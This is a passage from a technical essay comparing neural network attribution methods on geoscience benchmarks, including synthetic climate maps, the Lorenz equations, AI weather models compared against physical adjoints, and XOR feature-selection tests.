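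For images, Deng and colleagues favor equal shares, arguing that integrated gradients tend to give more of an interaction to bright pixels. This can't happen within a single product, where only the exponents determine the shares, but it can in a sum of several. Suppose the output is x₁²x₂ + x₁x₂², with x₁ = 10 and x₂ = 1. Swapping the two inputs leaves the formula unchanged, and the output is 110. Integrated gradients give 70 to x₁ and 40 to x₂, because the term in which x₁ has the higher power is ten times larger than the other. The Shapley value gives 55 to each. It is hard to say whether the brighter pixel should get the extra 15, since the same percentage change in each input changes the output more for x₁ than for x₂.

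Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think a single best method is unlikely, because different combinations of reasonable requirements single out different methods. Hama and colleagues argue that methods typically differ in how they define importance, not in how well they estimate an accepted definition. If so, more data or a better network would not settle how to divide a product among its inputs.

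## Climate maps: from a benchmark without interactions to a product of several fields

*Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience* (Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes, 2021) tests attribution methods on a function that doesn't multiply inputs together. Each input has one correct score because there is no product to divide among them. The setting is seasonal forecasting, where a network predicts the climate of one region from a world map of sea surface temperature. Nobody knows the real relationship exactly, so the researchers replaced it with a function they wrote themselves.

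Each map has 458 grid points on a 10-degree grid, and the value at each point is the difference from the normal temperature for the season. They generated a million random maps with the same correlations between points as in monthly observations. Neighbouring points therefore tend to be warm or cold together, as do some points that are far apart. The output is a sum with one term for each point:

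F(x) = C₁(x₁) + C₂(x₂) + … + C₄₅₈(x₄₅₈)

Each Cᵢ is a line through zero with five bends and random slopes, so warming by one degree can have a large effect even if cooling by one degree has almost none. Neighbouring points have similar slopes. With a baseline of zero, the true contribution of point i is Cᵢ(xᵢ).

Mamalakis and colleagues needed a nonlinear function, because most relationships in geoscience are nonlinear, and its form had to make each input's contribution "objectively derivable". A sum of separate terms is the simplest form that meets both conditions. With a term such as x₁x₂, they would also have had to choose a convention for dividing its contribution between the two inputs. They acknowledge that a sum may not represent more complex physical problems.

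They trained a network with six hidden layers on 900,000 of the maps. On the other 100,000, the network explained just over 99 percent of the variation in the output, while a linear regression explained 65 percent. The linear model therefore missed about a third of the variation, even though the function has no interactions.

For each test map, they calculated the correlation between each method's 458 scores and the 458 true contributions. The average correlation was about 0.8 for gradient times input, integrated gradients and occlusion, and about zero for the gradient alone.

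The gradient can get this result even when it describes the network accurately. Suppose the slope is 2 at two points, one a degree warmer than normal and the other a degree colder. Their contributions are 2 and −2, but both gradients are 2. Since the points are cold as often as they are warm, even the exact gradients of a linear function would have an average correlation of about zero with the contributions.

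The correlation of 0.8 is more surprising. Applied to the function itself, occlusion and integrated gradients would give exactly Cᵢ(xᵢ) and have a correlation of 1, so the shortfall has to come from the network, even though it predicted the output almost perfectly. Gradient times input would make errors even on the function itself, because the slope at the current temperature can differ from the average slope between zero and that temperature. It still did as well as the other two methods, which suggests that the network's departures from the function mattered more than the differences between the methods.

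This benchmark applies the strictest of the three standards, correct shares. It can't test whether a method finds the relevant positions, because all 458 points are relevant. The maps, outputs and true contributions are public as the *CSU Synthetic Attribution Benchmark Dataset* (2022), so anyone can repeat the test with another model.

### Shapes, and a hidden interaction

The same group then studied convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters and are common in work with maps. In *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) generated images of 65 by 65 pixels containing circular and square frames, with pixels set to 1 in the frames and 0 elsewhere. After training on 450,000 images, the network correctly identified which shape covered more area in slightly more than 99 percent of new images. In the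 true attribution, every pixel of a square counts equally towards "squares" and every pixel of a circle counts equally against it.

The study presents this task as another additively separable function, which doesn't seem right. As stated in an appendix, a pixel with the value 1 could belong to either shape, and only its neighbours show which. The pixels therefore interact, because the effect of each depends on the values of others. Giving each one an equal share of its frame's area is a convention, like the ones for dividing a product. The rule also doesn't determine what happens when one pixel is missing from a square, so there is no obvious correct answer for occlusion, which the study leaves out.

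In their examples, gradient times input and integrated gradients had correlations of 0.5 to 0.6 with the true attribution, as did Deep SHAP, a fast approximation to Shapley values. The best result, 0.8 to 0.9, came from a version of layer-wise relevance propagation. This method passes the output back through the network one layer at a time and divides it among the units of each layer. The study describes three problems that can distort the maps:

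- **Gradient shattering.** As networks get deeper, the gradients of neighbouring pixels become less and less related, until the map looks like random noise. Gradient times input and integrated gradients inherit the problem because they are built from gradients.
- **Lost signs.** One common rule for layer-wise relevance propagation only ever multiplies the output by positive fractions, so every score has the same sign as the output. The circles then appear to support the answer "squares". The correlation with the true attribution was only 0.1 to 0.2.
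- **No score for zero inputs.** They subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the first layer so that the network's outputs stayed the same. The frames were now 0 and the background −1. Gradient times input, and integrated gradients with a baseline of zero, gave the frames a score of zero and highlighted only their outlines.

The last problem also occurs when black pixels are compared with a black baseline. For integrated gradients, a baseline of −1 would solve it. Mamalakis and colleagues suggest reading such maps as explanations relative to an image of zeros. The zeros in the maps are then correct, but few users would want that comparison for the shifted images.

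They also trained a network to count atmospheric rivers in simulated weather. Its inputs were two components of the wind and the total water vapour above each point, which are close to the quantities multiplied to calculate vapour transport. The network was almost twice as deep as the one for shapes, and its gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients maps were too noisy to interpret. Deep SHAP and the best version of layer-wise relevance propagation highlighted winds near the two rivers that experts had marked. This is encouraging, but the network classified only 62 percent of the test images correctly, and the experts' outlines don't show which inputs it used. The maps can't show whether the network multiplied wind and vapour or recognised each separately.

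### Correlated grid points

Correlation between neighbouring points could explain how a network can predict the output so well and still get the contributions wrong. If x₂ is almost always equal to x₁, networks that compute 2x₁, x₁ + x₂ or 2x₂ predict about equally well, but each has a different correct attribution.

Krell, Mamalakis and colleagues measured the effect in *The influence of correlated features on neural network attribution methods in geoscience* (2025), using nine versions of the sea surface temperature benchmark with increasingly strong correlations. For each version, they trained ten networks from different random starts on each of four training sets, which ranged from 1,000 to a million maps. They explained the resulting 360 networks with the gradient, gradient times input and SHAP, which estimates Shapley values by sampling.

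Stronger correlation did not lower the average agreement with the true contributions. With 1,000 training maps, the average rose at first, perhaps because the smoother maps were easier to learn. But the spread grew sharply, so that some attributions matched the truth closely and others hardly at all. With a million training maps, a number few real climate records come near, the spread stayed small even at the strongest correlations.

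The spread seems to come from the networks, not the attribution methods. Krell and colleagues changed some of the inputs and checked whether the output moved as the scores predicted. These checks came out about as well with strong correlations as with weak ones, so the scores still described each network, but the networks had learned different functions. When the maps from the ten networks agreed more closely with each other, they also tended to agree more closely with the truth. This is useful because anyone can train several networks, whereas the true contributions are known only in a benchmark. However, agreement between the maps can't reveal an error that all the networks share.

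Scoring blocks of grid points instead of single points also raised agreement with the truth. Blocks of just two by two raised it substantially, because the networks had mostly shifted weight between close neighbours. Krell and colleagues got almost the same results whether they applied SHAP to whole blocks or added up the scores of the points inside them. They take this as evidence that correlation hadn't made SHAP less accurate.

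The two calculations have to agree for any additively separable function, though, and they can differ for a product. For the square-based box, for example, the Shapley method assigned the two edges of the base two thirds of the volume when they were treated as separate inputs, but half when they were treated as one. Krell and colleagues note that their results may depend on their use of an additive function, and that group size could reverse the explanation in an earlier study of a network for predicting coastal fog.

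### A product of three fields

Neither benchmark shows whether attribution finds a few relevant positions on maps that multiply each other. A small made-up example can illustrate what might happen. Take three input fields, each on a grid of 4 by 4, which gives 48 positions. The true output is the product of one position from each field, a × b × c. A network has learned this product but also responds slightly to the 45 irrelevant positions:

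g(x) = a × b × c + 0.01 × (sum of the other 45 inputs)

This network is excellent by the usual measure, explained variance. If the inputs are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, the product has a variance of 1 and the spurious terms have a combined variance of 45 × 0.01², or 0.0045, so the network explains more than 99.5 percent of the variance in the true output.

On one example map, the three factors are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, so their product is 0.01. The table compares the factors' scores with the score of an irrelevant position whose value is 2. The last two columns give the average absolute scores over many random maps. The baseline is zero.

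| Method | Factors on this map | Irrelevant position on this map | Average for a factor | Average for an irrelevant position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.1, 0.05, 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.01 |
| Gradient times input | 0.01 each | 0.02 | 0.51 | 0.008 |
| Occlusion | 0.01 each | 0.02 | 0.51 | 0.008 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.0033 each | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.008 |
| Shapley value | 0.0033 each | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.008 |

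The gradient ranks the three factors above all other positions, so its top-3 score is 1. The other methods rank the irrelevant position first. For gradient times input and occlusion, any irrelevant position with a value above 1 or below −1 outranks the factors, and on a random map about 14 of the 45 irrelevant positions do. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value divide the product by three, which lowers the threshold to a third, and about 33 irrelevant positions exceed it in magnitude. All these scores describe g correctly. On this map, the product contributes less to the output than the irrelevant position does.

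Small products like this one are common enough to affect the average scores. Over random maps, the average top-3 score is about 0.96 for the gradient, 0.85 for both occlusion and gradient times input, and 0.71 for both integrated gradients and the Shapley value. Guessing would score 0.06.

The example favours the gradient in two ways. All the spurious weights are equal, so no irrelevant position can have a gradient above 0.01, and all the fields have the same scale. If the third field were in units that made its numbers a hundred times larger, the gradient of c would fall to 0.0002, below the gradients of the 30 irrelevant positions in the other two fields. Standardising the fields first avoids this, but "a small change" then means a small change relative to each field's usual variation.

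No method works on a map where two of the factors are zero, because all three factors then score zero. The irrelevant positions still have gradients of 0.01, and the other methods also give them nonzero scores unless their values are zero. The top-3 score is therefore 0, which is worse than guessing. Exact zeros are rare in temperature but common in fields such as rainfall or cloud water.

Averaging the attributions over maps solves most of these problems if we ignore their signs. The gradient with respect to a is b × c, and the average absolute value of a product of two independent standard normal numbers is 2/π, or about 0.64, which is 64 times the spurious weight. All the other methods also clearly separate the factors from the irrelevant positions.

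Averaging the signed gradients has the opposite effect. Since b × c is negative as often as it is positive, its average approaches zero as the number of maps grows. The spurious weights are 0.01 on every map, so they don't cancel. With a million maps, the average gradient of a factor is typically around 0.001, and all three factors rank below all 45 irrelevant positions.

Even the average of absolute gradients can miss factors if the product is usually zero. Suppose b is zero on 99 percent of maps. The average for a and c then falls from 0.64 to 0.0064, which is below the spurious weight, while the average for b stays at 0.64. An analyst would find b, which switches the effect on, but miss a and c, which determine its size.

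An average also can't show which positions mattered on a particular day. If those positions move, as when a storm crosses the ocean, the average spreads them over the storm's whole path.

### Clouds from seven fields

Nobody knows which positions are relevant in real weather data, but attributions can be compared with another way of finding the fields that matter. Wörl (2026), in *Reliability of Neural Networks as Diagnostic Tools for Information Extraction*, trained networks to predict satellite pictures of clouds over the ocean. The inputs came from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines a physical model with observations. They were temperature, humidity, cloud liquid water, cloud ice, two components of horizontal wind, and vertical wind, all at 49 heights on a grid of 120 by 80 points, which gives about 3.3 million input values for each picture.

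The predictions had an average correlation of 0.76 with the real pictures. A standard physical calculation of cloud thickness from the same data reached 0.54, so the networks had learned something about clouds that this calculation doesn't use.

To find out what the models had learned, Wörl calculated the gradient of each output pixel with respect to the inputs around it. Temperature near the surface and humidity up to a height of about 12 kilometres dominated the gradients. In one scene from the South Pacific, temperature mattered most inside a cloud and humidity near its edge.

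She also trained new networks on one field at a time and measured how much accuracy they lost. Humidity alone did best and horizontal wind did worst. Temperature alone did fairly well in the tropics but less well at middle latitudes. Vertical wind did not stand out in the gradient maps, yet in an example from near the equator, the network trained on it alone reproduced much of the large-scale cloud pattern.

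The two approaches therefore agree about humidity but not entirely about temperature and vertical wind. Both can be right, because a gradient measures how a network given all seven fields responds to one of them, while retraining measures how well a new network can predict from that field alone. As with the two genes that rise and fall together, a network may not use a field that would predict just as well on its own. Weather fields share some information, since rising air cools and its vapour condenses. Wörl accordingly warns that fields with little weight in the gradient maps can still be important for prediction.

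Retraining on single fields also has a serious weakness when inputs multiply each other. In the three-field example, a network given only the first field has a but not b or c. The product of b and c is positive as often as it is negative, so the best prediction is zero whatever the value of a. Each single-field network would explain none of the variation, and neither would a network with two of the fields. All three fields would therefore appear useless. Removing one field at a time from the full set would give the right answer here, since the accuracy would fall from almost perfect to nothing whichever field was removed. But that test fails when fields are copies of each other, because removing one of them does not lower the accuracy.

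The cloud networks kept much of their accuracy with a single field, so clouds are evidently not a product of this extreme kind. The networks lost more accuracy at middle latitudes than in the tropics, which Wörl interprets as a sign that mid-latitude clouds depend more on the joint state of several fields. This may be true even if the fields don't interact. If an output is the sum of three independent terms of equal variance, one from each field, a single field explains only a third of the variation. To distinguish a sum from a product, we would need to train networks on pairs and larger groups of fields, and even then correlations could hide the difference, as in the example from König and colleagues.

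### Maps that change with the random start

Training begins from random weights, so two networks with the same design and data end up different. Wörl first studied this effect in image classifiers. She trained 30 networks of each design and calculated, for each picture, the average map and how much the individual maps varied around it. The signal-to-noise ratio is the overall size of the average divided by the overall size of the variation. A ratio below 1 means that the differences between networks are larger than what they have in common.

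The ratio for the gradient was between 0.43 and 0.59, depending on the design and the set of pictures. Integrated gradients did slightly better, at 0.58 to 0.74, and SHAP did worse, at 0.25 to 0.42. Only GradCAM, which produces coarse maps from the inner layers of a network, exceeded 1. The networks in one of these groups all classified between 87 and 89 percent of the pictures correctly, so the differences could not be seen from their accuracy. For one photograph of a golf ball, which Wörl selected because the contrast was strong, two networks highlighted areas that hardly overlapped.

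Her remedy is to average the maps from many networks, which divides the noise by the square root of the number of networks. With 30 networks, the ratio improves about 5.5 times. In the three-field example, suppose each spurious weight is independently 0.01 or −0.01 with equal probability in each network. Averaging 30 networks reduces the typical size of these weights to about 0.002. On the map where the factors are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, gradient times input then typically gives about 0.004 to an irrelevant position with the value 2, while each factor still gets 0.01.

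This average has to keep the signs so that errors in opposite directions cancel, whereas an average over maps has to ignore the signs. It still explains a single map. It can't help when two factors are zero or remove errors that all the networks make.

Wörl then trained 40 cloud networks from different random starts. They were almost equally accurate, and the signal-to-noise ratio was often above 2 for humidity, temperature and cloud liquid water. She concludes that maps are much more stable in this task than in image classification, perhaps because the network predicts a continuous quantity rather than a category.

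The comparison overstates the difference because Wörl ignored the signs of the gradients before averaging for the clouds but not for the image classifiers. If the gradients were noise, normally distributed around zero, the ratio would approach zero with signs but would be about 1.3 without them. Ratios above 2 exceed this, so the strength of the response to humidity and temperature at each height does seem to be similar across networks. But more of either could still make a cloud brighter in one network and darker in another. The ratios for wind were lower at most heights, but its gradients were also small in almost every network, so Wörl attributes the low ratios to weak relevance rather than instability. The poor results of the networks trained only on horizontal wind fit this explanation.

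## The Lorenz equations: a physical system whose laws contain products

In 1963 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published three equations that combine known laws with products of variables, a combination that neither the additive climate benchmark nor real weather data offers. They are a drastically simplified model of a fluid layer heated from below. The variable x measures how fast the fluid circulates, y is the temperature difference between rising and sinking currents, and z measures how far the vertical temperature profile departs from a straight line:

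dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

The second equation contains the product x·z and the third contains x·y. The table gives the derivative of each rate of change with respect to each variable.

| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| dx/dt | −10 | 10 | 0 |
| dy/dt | 28 − z | −1 | −x |
| dz/dt | y | x | −8/3 |

Without the products, all nine entries would be constants, and a small change would have the same effect in every state. Because of the products, a higher x makes y rise faster when z is below 28 but more slowly when z is above 28. The state circles one of two lobes for a while and then crosses to the other. Near the crossing, where x and y are close to zero, a small change can determine which lobe the state circles next.

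In *Evaluating Explainable AI Methods for Geoscientific Regression*, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) trained a network with three hidden layers to predict the state 0.25 time units ahead, or 25 steps of their numerical solver. The network's typical error was 0.62 percent of a standard deviation, so it explained more than 99.99 percent of the variance.

Although z is missing from the first equation, it affects y, which soon affects x. Over 25 steps every input affects every output, so all three inputs are relevant and any ranking of them would get a perfect top-3 score. The study can test whether a method gets the direction, order and size of the effects right, but not whether it can find relevant inputs among irrelevant ones.

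### Which variable matters most?

Attribution methods can disagree about the most influential variable even when we apply them to one of the equations directly. Take dy/dt at x = 1, y = 2 and z = 20, where it equals 6. With a baseline of zero, the scores are:

| Method | x | y | z | Largest in size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 8 | −1 | −1 | x |
| Gradient times input | 8 | −2 | −20 | z |
| Occlusion | 8 | −2 | −20 | z |
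| Integrated gradients | 18 | −2 | −10 | x |
| Shapley value | 18 | −2 | −10 | x |

The disagreement depends on the baseline. On average, z is about 23.5, and x and y are zero. If we measure from this average state, gradient times input and occlusion give scores of 8, −2 and 3.5 for x, y and z, while integrated gradients and the Shapley value give 6.25, −2 and 1.75. All five methods then rank x first, and the score for z changes sign.

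Higgs and colleagues standardised their inputs, so zero meant the average state. Their attribution maps still differed sharply near the crossing between the lobes. The gradient gave x and y their largest scores there, because a small change in either can send the state to the other lobe. Gradient times input and integrated gradients gave them small scores, because both variables are close to average there. The maps also changed with the baseline. When the team moved the baseline for integrated gradients to the far edge of the left lobe, scores were close to zero near that edge and grew towards the right lobe. Shapley values calculated using real states near the one being explained produced a map much like the gradient's.

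### References from the equations

To check the network's scores, Higgs and colleagues calculated three references from the equations alone. The basic one is the tangent-linear model, which tracks a very small change in the initial state through all 25 steps. At each step, the derivatives in the first table determine how the change grows, shrinks or spreads to other variables. This gives a three-by-three matrix J, where Jₒᵢ is the exact gradient of output o with respect to input i.

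The other two references put J into the formulas of other methods:

state-weighted: xᵢ × Jₒᵢ

path-integrated: (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × the average of Jₒᵢ on the straight line from x′ to x

The first matches gradient times input, and the second matches integrated gradients. The study also groups three versions of layer-wise relevance propagation with the first, and exact Shapley values with the second.

They sampled 500 states, which gives 4,500 scores per method, one for each combination of state, output and input. Four measures compare these scores with a reference:

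- Sign agreement is the share of scores with the same sign as the reference, leaving out zeros and the quarter of the reference values closest to zero. Guessing would score about one half.
- Dominant-variable accuracy is the share of the 1,500 combinations of state and output in which the method and the reference give the largest absolute score to the same input. Guessing would score one third.
- Rank correlation compares the order of the three inputs by absolute score and averages the result over the same combinations.
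- Magnitude correlation is the correlation between the absolute scores and the absolute reference values, with all 4,500 pooled.

Each family of methods scored highest against its own reference. Sign agreement was 0.90 to 1.00 with the matching reference and 0.65 to 0.76 with another family's. Magnitude correlation fell much further, from a range of 0.86 to 0.99 to a range of 0.19 to 0.33. The magnitude figures exclude the version of layer-wise relevance propagation that passes on only positive contributions. Its signed scores had a correlation of 0.68 with gradient times input, while the other two versions reached 0.95.

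Higgs and colleagues explain the fairly high sign agreement between families by saying that the equations fix the sign of each gradient, so all three references share it. This can't be true of every pair of families, because gradient times input reverses the gradient's sign whenever the input is below average. The Lorenz system's lobes are symmetric, so x and y are below average half the time. For these two inputs, the gradient and gradient times input should therefore agree in sign only about half the time. The study's correlations between these two families' signed scores, which lie between −0.08 and 0.02, fit this better.

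Dominant-variable accuracy is a weak test here, because random guessing is right a third of the time. Higgs and colleagues point out that the measure can also penalise a good method when the top two inputs have nearly equal scores. Products make such near-ties likely, since most methods score the two factors of a term like xy equally when the baseline is zero. A tiny error in the network can then change which one ranks first.

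### Is there one true explanation?

Higgs and colleagues conclude that no single true explanation exists and that each reference is a ground truth only for its own family. Their experiment doesn't really test this, because the agreement within families follows almost automatically from how they built the references. Gradient times input and the state-weighted reference apply the same formula, one to the network's gradients and the other to the true gradients. If the network has learned the true gradients, the two will match whatever the formula is.

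Even an arbitrary method would pass this test. Suppose someone multiplies the gradient by 1 for x, 2 for y and 3 for z, in alphabetical order, and multiplies the tangent-linear model by the same numbers to get a matching reference. The scores would agree with that reference about as well as the plain gradient agrees with its own. High agreement with a matching reference is useful evidence that the network learned the physics and that the software computed the formula correctly, but it doesn't help a scientist choose a method.

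That choice depends on the question, and some questions have one right answer. To decide which one instrument to buy a better version of, a forecaster can multiply the gradient for each variable by its typical measurement error, at least while the errors are small. The occlusion score for y gives how much the forecast would have differed had y been average. Only a question about shares, such as how much of today's departure from the average forecast came from each variable, needs a convention for dividing each product among its variables.

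The comparison of seven methods did not include occlusion, although a reference for it would have been easy to calculate. Each state would need four runs of the Lorenz equations, one from the actual values and three that each replace one variable with its average. Running all eight combinations of actual and average values would also give an exact reference for the Shapley value. Without that reference, the Shapley value's score against the path-integrated reference mixes the network's errors with the difference between the two formulas.

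For a single small step of the equations, that difference disappears because no variable has a power above 1. Over several steps, later steps multiply the results of earlier ones and create terms such as x²y, for which the two formulas give different results.

### Accurate forecasts with inaccurate gradients

A network can make very accurate forecasts and still have inaccurate gradients, because training usually penalizes errors only in its outputs. If its error is 0.01 × sin(50x), its output is off by at most 0.01, but its slope can be off by as much as 0.5.

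The states of the Lorenz system lie close to an almost two-dimensional surface, so the training data contain very little information about what happens off it. Changing x while holding y and z fixed generally moves the state off this surface. A network could therefore predict every state the system visits and still have gradients that differ from the tangent-linear model.

Higgs and colleagues tested whether the match between the network's explanations and their references varied with anisotropy, a property of J. The equations stretch a tiny ball of initial states into an ellipsoid by the time of the forecast. Anisotropy is the ratio of the ellipsoid's longest axis to its shortest, and it is high in the unstable region between the lobes. For six of the seven methods, disagreement with the matching reference fell as anisotropy rose (rank correlations of −0.46 to −0.80), while forecast error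 rose (rank correlation of 0.23). The explanations therefore tended to be least accurate in the stable parts of the lobes, where the forecasts tended to be best.

In their interpretation, many wrong sets of gradients can still produce good forecasts in the lobes, because errors grow slowly there, while between the lobes a network needs roughly the right gradients to forecast at all. This is plausible, but the way they measured disagreement could produce much of the same pattern. They used one minus the cosine similarity, which compares the relative values in two sets of scores and ignores their overall size. An error of a given size changes the relative values more when the true values are small.

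True gradients do tend to be smaller where anisotropy is low. The diagonal entries in the first table always add up to about −13.7, so the ball shrinks to about 3 percent of its volume over the forecast, wherever it starts. At a fixed volume, a less elongated ellipsoid usually has a shorter longest axis, and so smaller gradients.

Suppose the network's gradient errors have a combined size of 0.3 everywhere and point in a direction unrelated to the true gradients. The disagreement is then about 0.002 where the true gradients have a combined size of 5, and about 0.042 where their size is 1. That is more than twenty times as large, even though the errors are the same size in both places. We would need the absolute size of the gradient errors in each region to separate the two explanations. The correlation of 0.23 is also weak, so the contrast between forecasts and explanations is a tendency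 with many exceptions.

### Weather models and physical adjoints

Meteorologists calculated gradients of this kind long before they used neural networks. An adjoint model applies the steps of a tangent-linear model in reverse, so one backward run gives the gradient of a single forecast quantity with respect to every input. *What Is an Adjoint Model?* (Errico, 1997) describes sensitivity analysis as the main application, from which all the others follow. Neural network software computes the same kind of gradient by backpropagation, so researchers can compare an AI weather model with a physical one.

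*Exploring the Use of Machine Learning Weather Models in Data Assimilation* (Tian, Holdaway and Kleist, 2024) compares the gradients of two weather models with the adjoint of a physical model, MPAS-A. The two are GraphCast, a neural network, and NeuralGCM, which combines physical equations with learned components. Higgs and colleagues review the team's 2026 paper on the same comparison. One test measured how the temperature at a single point in the jet stream depended on the weather six hours earlier. In MPAS-A's adjoint, it depended on temperatures upstream, along a wave pattern. GraphCast's gradient for temperature was zero everywhere except at the point itself, but its gradient for wind had a similar upstream pattern, with more noise. NeuralGCM's gradients had recognisable upstream structure but were noisy at several heights.

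When Tian and colleagues calculated the same quantity forwards and backwards through GraphCast, the results agreed to 15 digits. So the gradients described the network correctly, and the network seems to have learned something unphysical about temperature.

The evidence on humidity is weaker. GraphCast's humidity gradients were about ten times larger than MPAS-A's, but the MPAS-A adjoint leaves out processes too small for its grid, including convection. Moisture affects the weather partly through those processes, so MPAS-A's gradients may be too small.

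Other comparisons have found closer agreement. In *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?*, Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues (2025) studied what determined the kinetic energy of cyclone Xynthia's wind over the Bay of Biscay 36 hours ahead. The AI model's gradients and the adjoint of a physics-based model both highlighted a narrow filament of moisture inside an atmospheric river. The AI model also responded to conditions high in the atmosphere for no known physical reason. The comparison covers only one storm, and it is qualitative because the two models differ in their variables, resolution and starting data.

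*Machine Learning Forecast Sensitivity* (Doyle and Lloveras, 2026) reports correlations of at least 0.7 between machine-learning and physical gradients in more than 100 cases, for forecasts of about 48 hours. This is much broader evidence than one storm, but at a correlation of 0.7 the two gradients share only about half of their variation. The choice of forecast quantity may partly explain the contrast with GraphCast's poor results. Tian and colleagues explained the forecast at one grid point, while the Xynthia study explained the forecast for a whole region, and averaging over a region can cancel noise in the gradients.

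### A matched comparison

An AI model and a physical model may disagree because they differ in resolution or variables. *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models* (Chen, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) removed this problem by using one simulation to produce both the training data and the adjoint. The simulation modeled Rayleigh–Bénard convection, the heated fluid that Lorenz reduced to three variables, over a full two-dimensional grid. Four networks trained to predict the flow all kept their average relative error below about 12 percent for 100 steps.

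The team then calculated how the average temperature in a small region depended on the temperature and velocity everywhere 20 steps earlier. The table shows results averaged over the test cases and lists the networks in order of forecast accuracy.

| Network | Relative error of the gradients | Cosine similarity with the adjoint |
|---|---|---|
| IFactFormer-RB | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Swin Transformer | about 2 | about 0.3 |
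| AFNO | 1.4 | about 0.5 |
| FNO | about 2 | about 0.3 |

Three of the four networks had gradients with a relative error above 1, which is worse than a map of zeros would score. The best forecaster also had the best gradients, but the second-best forecaster's gradients were no better than the worst forecaster's. Four networks are too few to establish how closely forecast skill and gradient accuracy are related in general, but they are enough to show that a low forecast error doesn't guarantee useful gradients. This is more direct evidence than the Lorenz study because it compares several networks on the same cases.

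Chen and colleagues also changed the initial states by finite amounts and found that each network responded much as its own gradients predicted. The gradients therefore accurately described even the networks that had learned the wrong dependencies. Their second application is a network that predicts El Niño, for which no adjoint exists. They used three checks there, one of which was whether the network responds to changes as its gradients predict. All four convection networks passed that check, including the three with poor gradients, so it can't show that the El Niño network learned the right physics. The other two checks, consistency across events and agreement with known precursors, are less direct but more relevant.

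A weather model may not need correct physical gradients to forecast well. Accurate AI weather models lack the butterfly effect, in which tiny errors at small scales grow very quickly and spread to larger ones. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) attribute this absence to training data that omit small and fast processes, which lets a network learn their effect on large scales without their rapid error growth.

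They tested the idea on Lorenz 96, a later system in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. A network trained on all the variables reproduced the true rate of error growth fairly well. A network trained on only the slow variables, at intervals ten times longer, had error growth about eight times slower than the real system but forecast the slow variables about seven times better. Pangu-Weather, an AI weather model with separate versions for different time steps, showed a similar pattern. The version with one-hour steps came closer to physical error growth than the version with 24-hour steps, but its forecasts remained skilful for only 2.0 days instead of 9.3. Some of that loss may arise simply because the one-hour version takes 24 times as many steps to cover the same period, which gives its own errors more chances to accumulate.

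## Two relevant columns hidden among up to two thousand irrelevant ones

The Lorenz equations have no irrelevant inputs, but the tables of random numbers that Passemiers, Folco and colleagues (2023) used in *How Good Neural Networks Interpretation Methods Really Are?* have up to 2,046. They tested whether 20 methods could find the two relevant columns in each table.

Each table has 1,000 rows, and the number of columns doubles from 2 to 2,048, which makes eleven sizes. All values are random numbers between 0 and 1. In the XOR task, a row is positive when

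(x₀ − 0.5)(0.5 − x₁) ≥ 0

so the label is the sign of a product. The labels contain no noise, and the other columns have nothing to do with them.

For each table, the team rescaled the inputs to run from −1 to 1 and trained a small network with two hidden layers of 16 units. They then applied ten attribution methods to the network, using zero, the middle of the input range, as the baseline for methods that need one. To get one score per column, they averaged the absolute scores over rows the network had not trained on. They repeated this for six splits of the data at each size.

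The other ten methods include LassoNet, a network that learns to ignore most of its columns during training. A random forest combines many decision trees and ranks columns by how much they help to separate the two classes, and TreeSHAP calculates Shapley values for such a forest. The filter mRMR needs no model and selects columns that share information with the label but not with each other. The table shows top-2 scores in percent, averaged over all sizes, for XOR and a second task called RING.

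| Method | XOR | RING |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 53.8 | 25.8 |
| Gradient times input | 54.5 | 26.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 53.0 | 24.2 |
| Occlusion | 54.5 | 25.0 |
| Shapley value, by sampling | 52.3 | 23.5 |
| LassoNet | 81.8 | 34.8 |
| Random forest | 54.5 | 100 |
| TreeSHAP | 40.2 | 100 |
| mRMR | 12.5 | 100 |

Guessing would average about 18 percent across the eleven table sizes. With m columns, the chance level is 2/m, so the average is (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … + 1/1,024)/11. About half of this comes from the two-column table, where every ranking scores 100 percent, which adds 9 points to every method's average.

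The average for mRMR probably leaves out the two-column table, which would explain why it looks worse than guessing. Eleven sizes, six splits and two columns make 132 places to fill, and the reported 12.5 percent of 132 is 16.5, which is not a whole number. With ten sizes, 12.5 percent is 15 places out of 120, and guessing would average 10 percent.

### Why ten methods got nearly the same score

All ten attribution methods scored between 52.3 and 54.5 percent on XOR, or 69 to 72 of the 132 places, even though they treat products very differently. If we applied the five methods in the table directly to the product, each would score 100 percent at every size, because the irrelevant columns would get exactly zero. The losses must therefore come from the networks.

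The scores fit this explanation. A method that finds both columns in the six tables with up to 64 columns, and neither in the five larger ones, scores 6/11, or 54.5 percent. Passemiers and colleagues report that most methods got much worse from 128 columns upwards. LassoNet's 81.8 percent is 9/11, and its predictions remained good up to 512 columns, the ninth size. A network that has failed to learn the rule would not be expected to respond more to x₀ and x₁ than to other columns, so even a perfect description of that network would not reveal them.

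A search through every pair of columns would easily find the two relevant ones, even in a table with 2,048 columns and about 2.1 million pairs. The XOR rule matches all 1,000 labels for the right pair but only about half for a typical wrong pair, and the best wrong pair would match about 58 percent by chance. Training the network is harder because neither relevant column predicts the label alone, which leaves little signal to learn from. At the largest size, the network's first layer has 32,768 weights to fit with about 670 rows.

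In the RING task, a row is positive when the point (x₀, x₁) lies in a ring around the centre of the square. The distance from the centre depends on a sum of two squares, so the rule doesn't multiply x₀ by x₁, but the networks did even worse than on XOR. With more than 32 columns, their predictions were close to chance. The product therefore can't be the whole reason for the poor results on XOR. RING isn't a perfect comparison, however, because its inputs still interact. Whether a change in x₀ moves a point into the ring depends on x₁.

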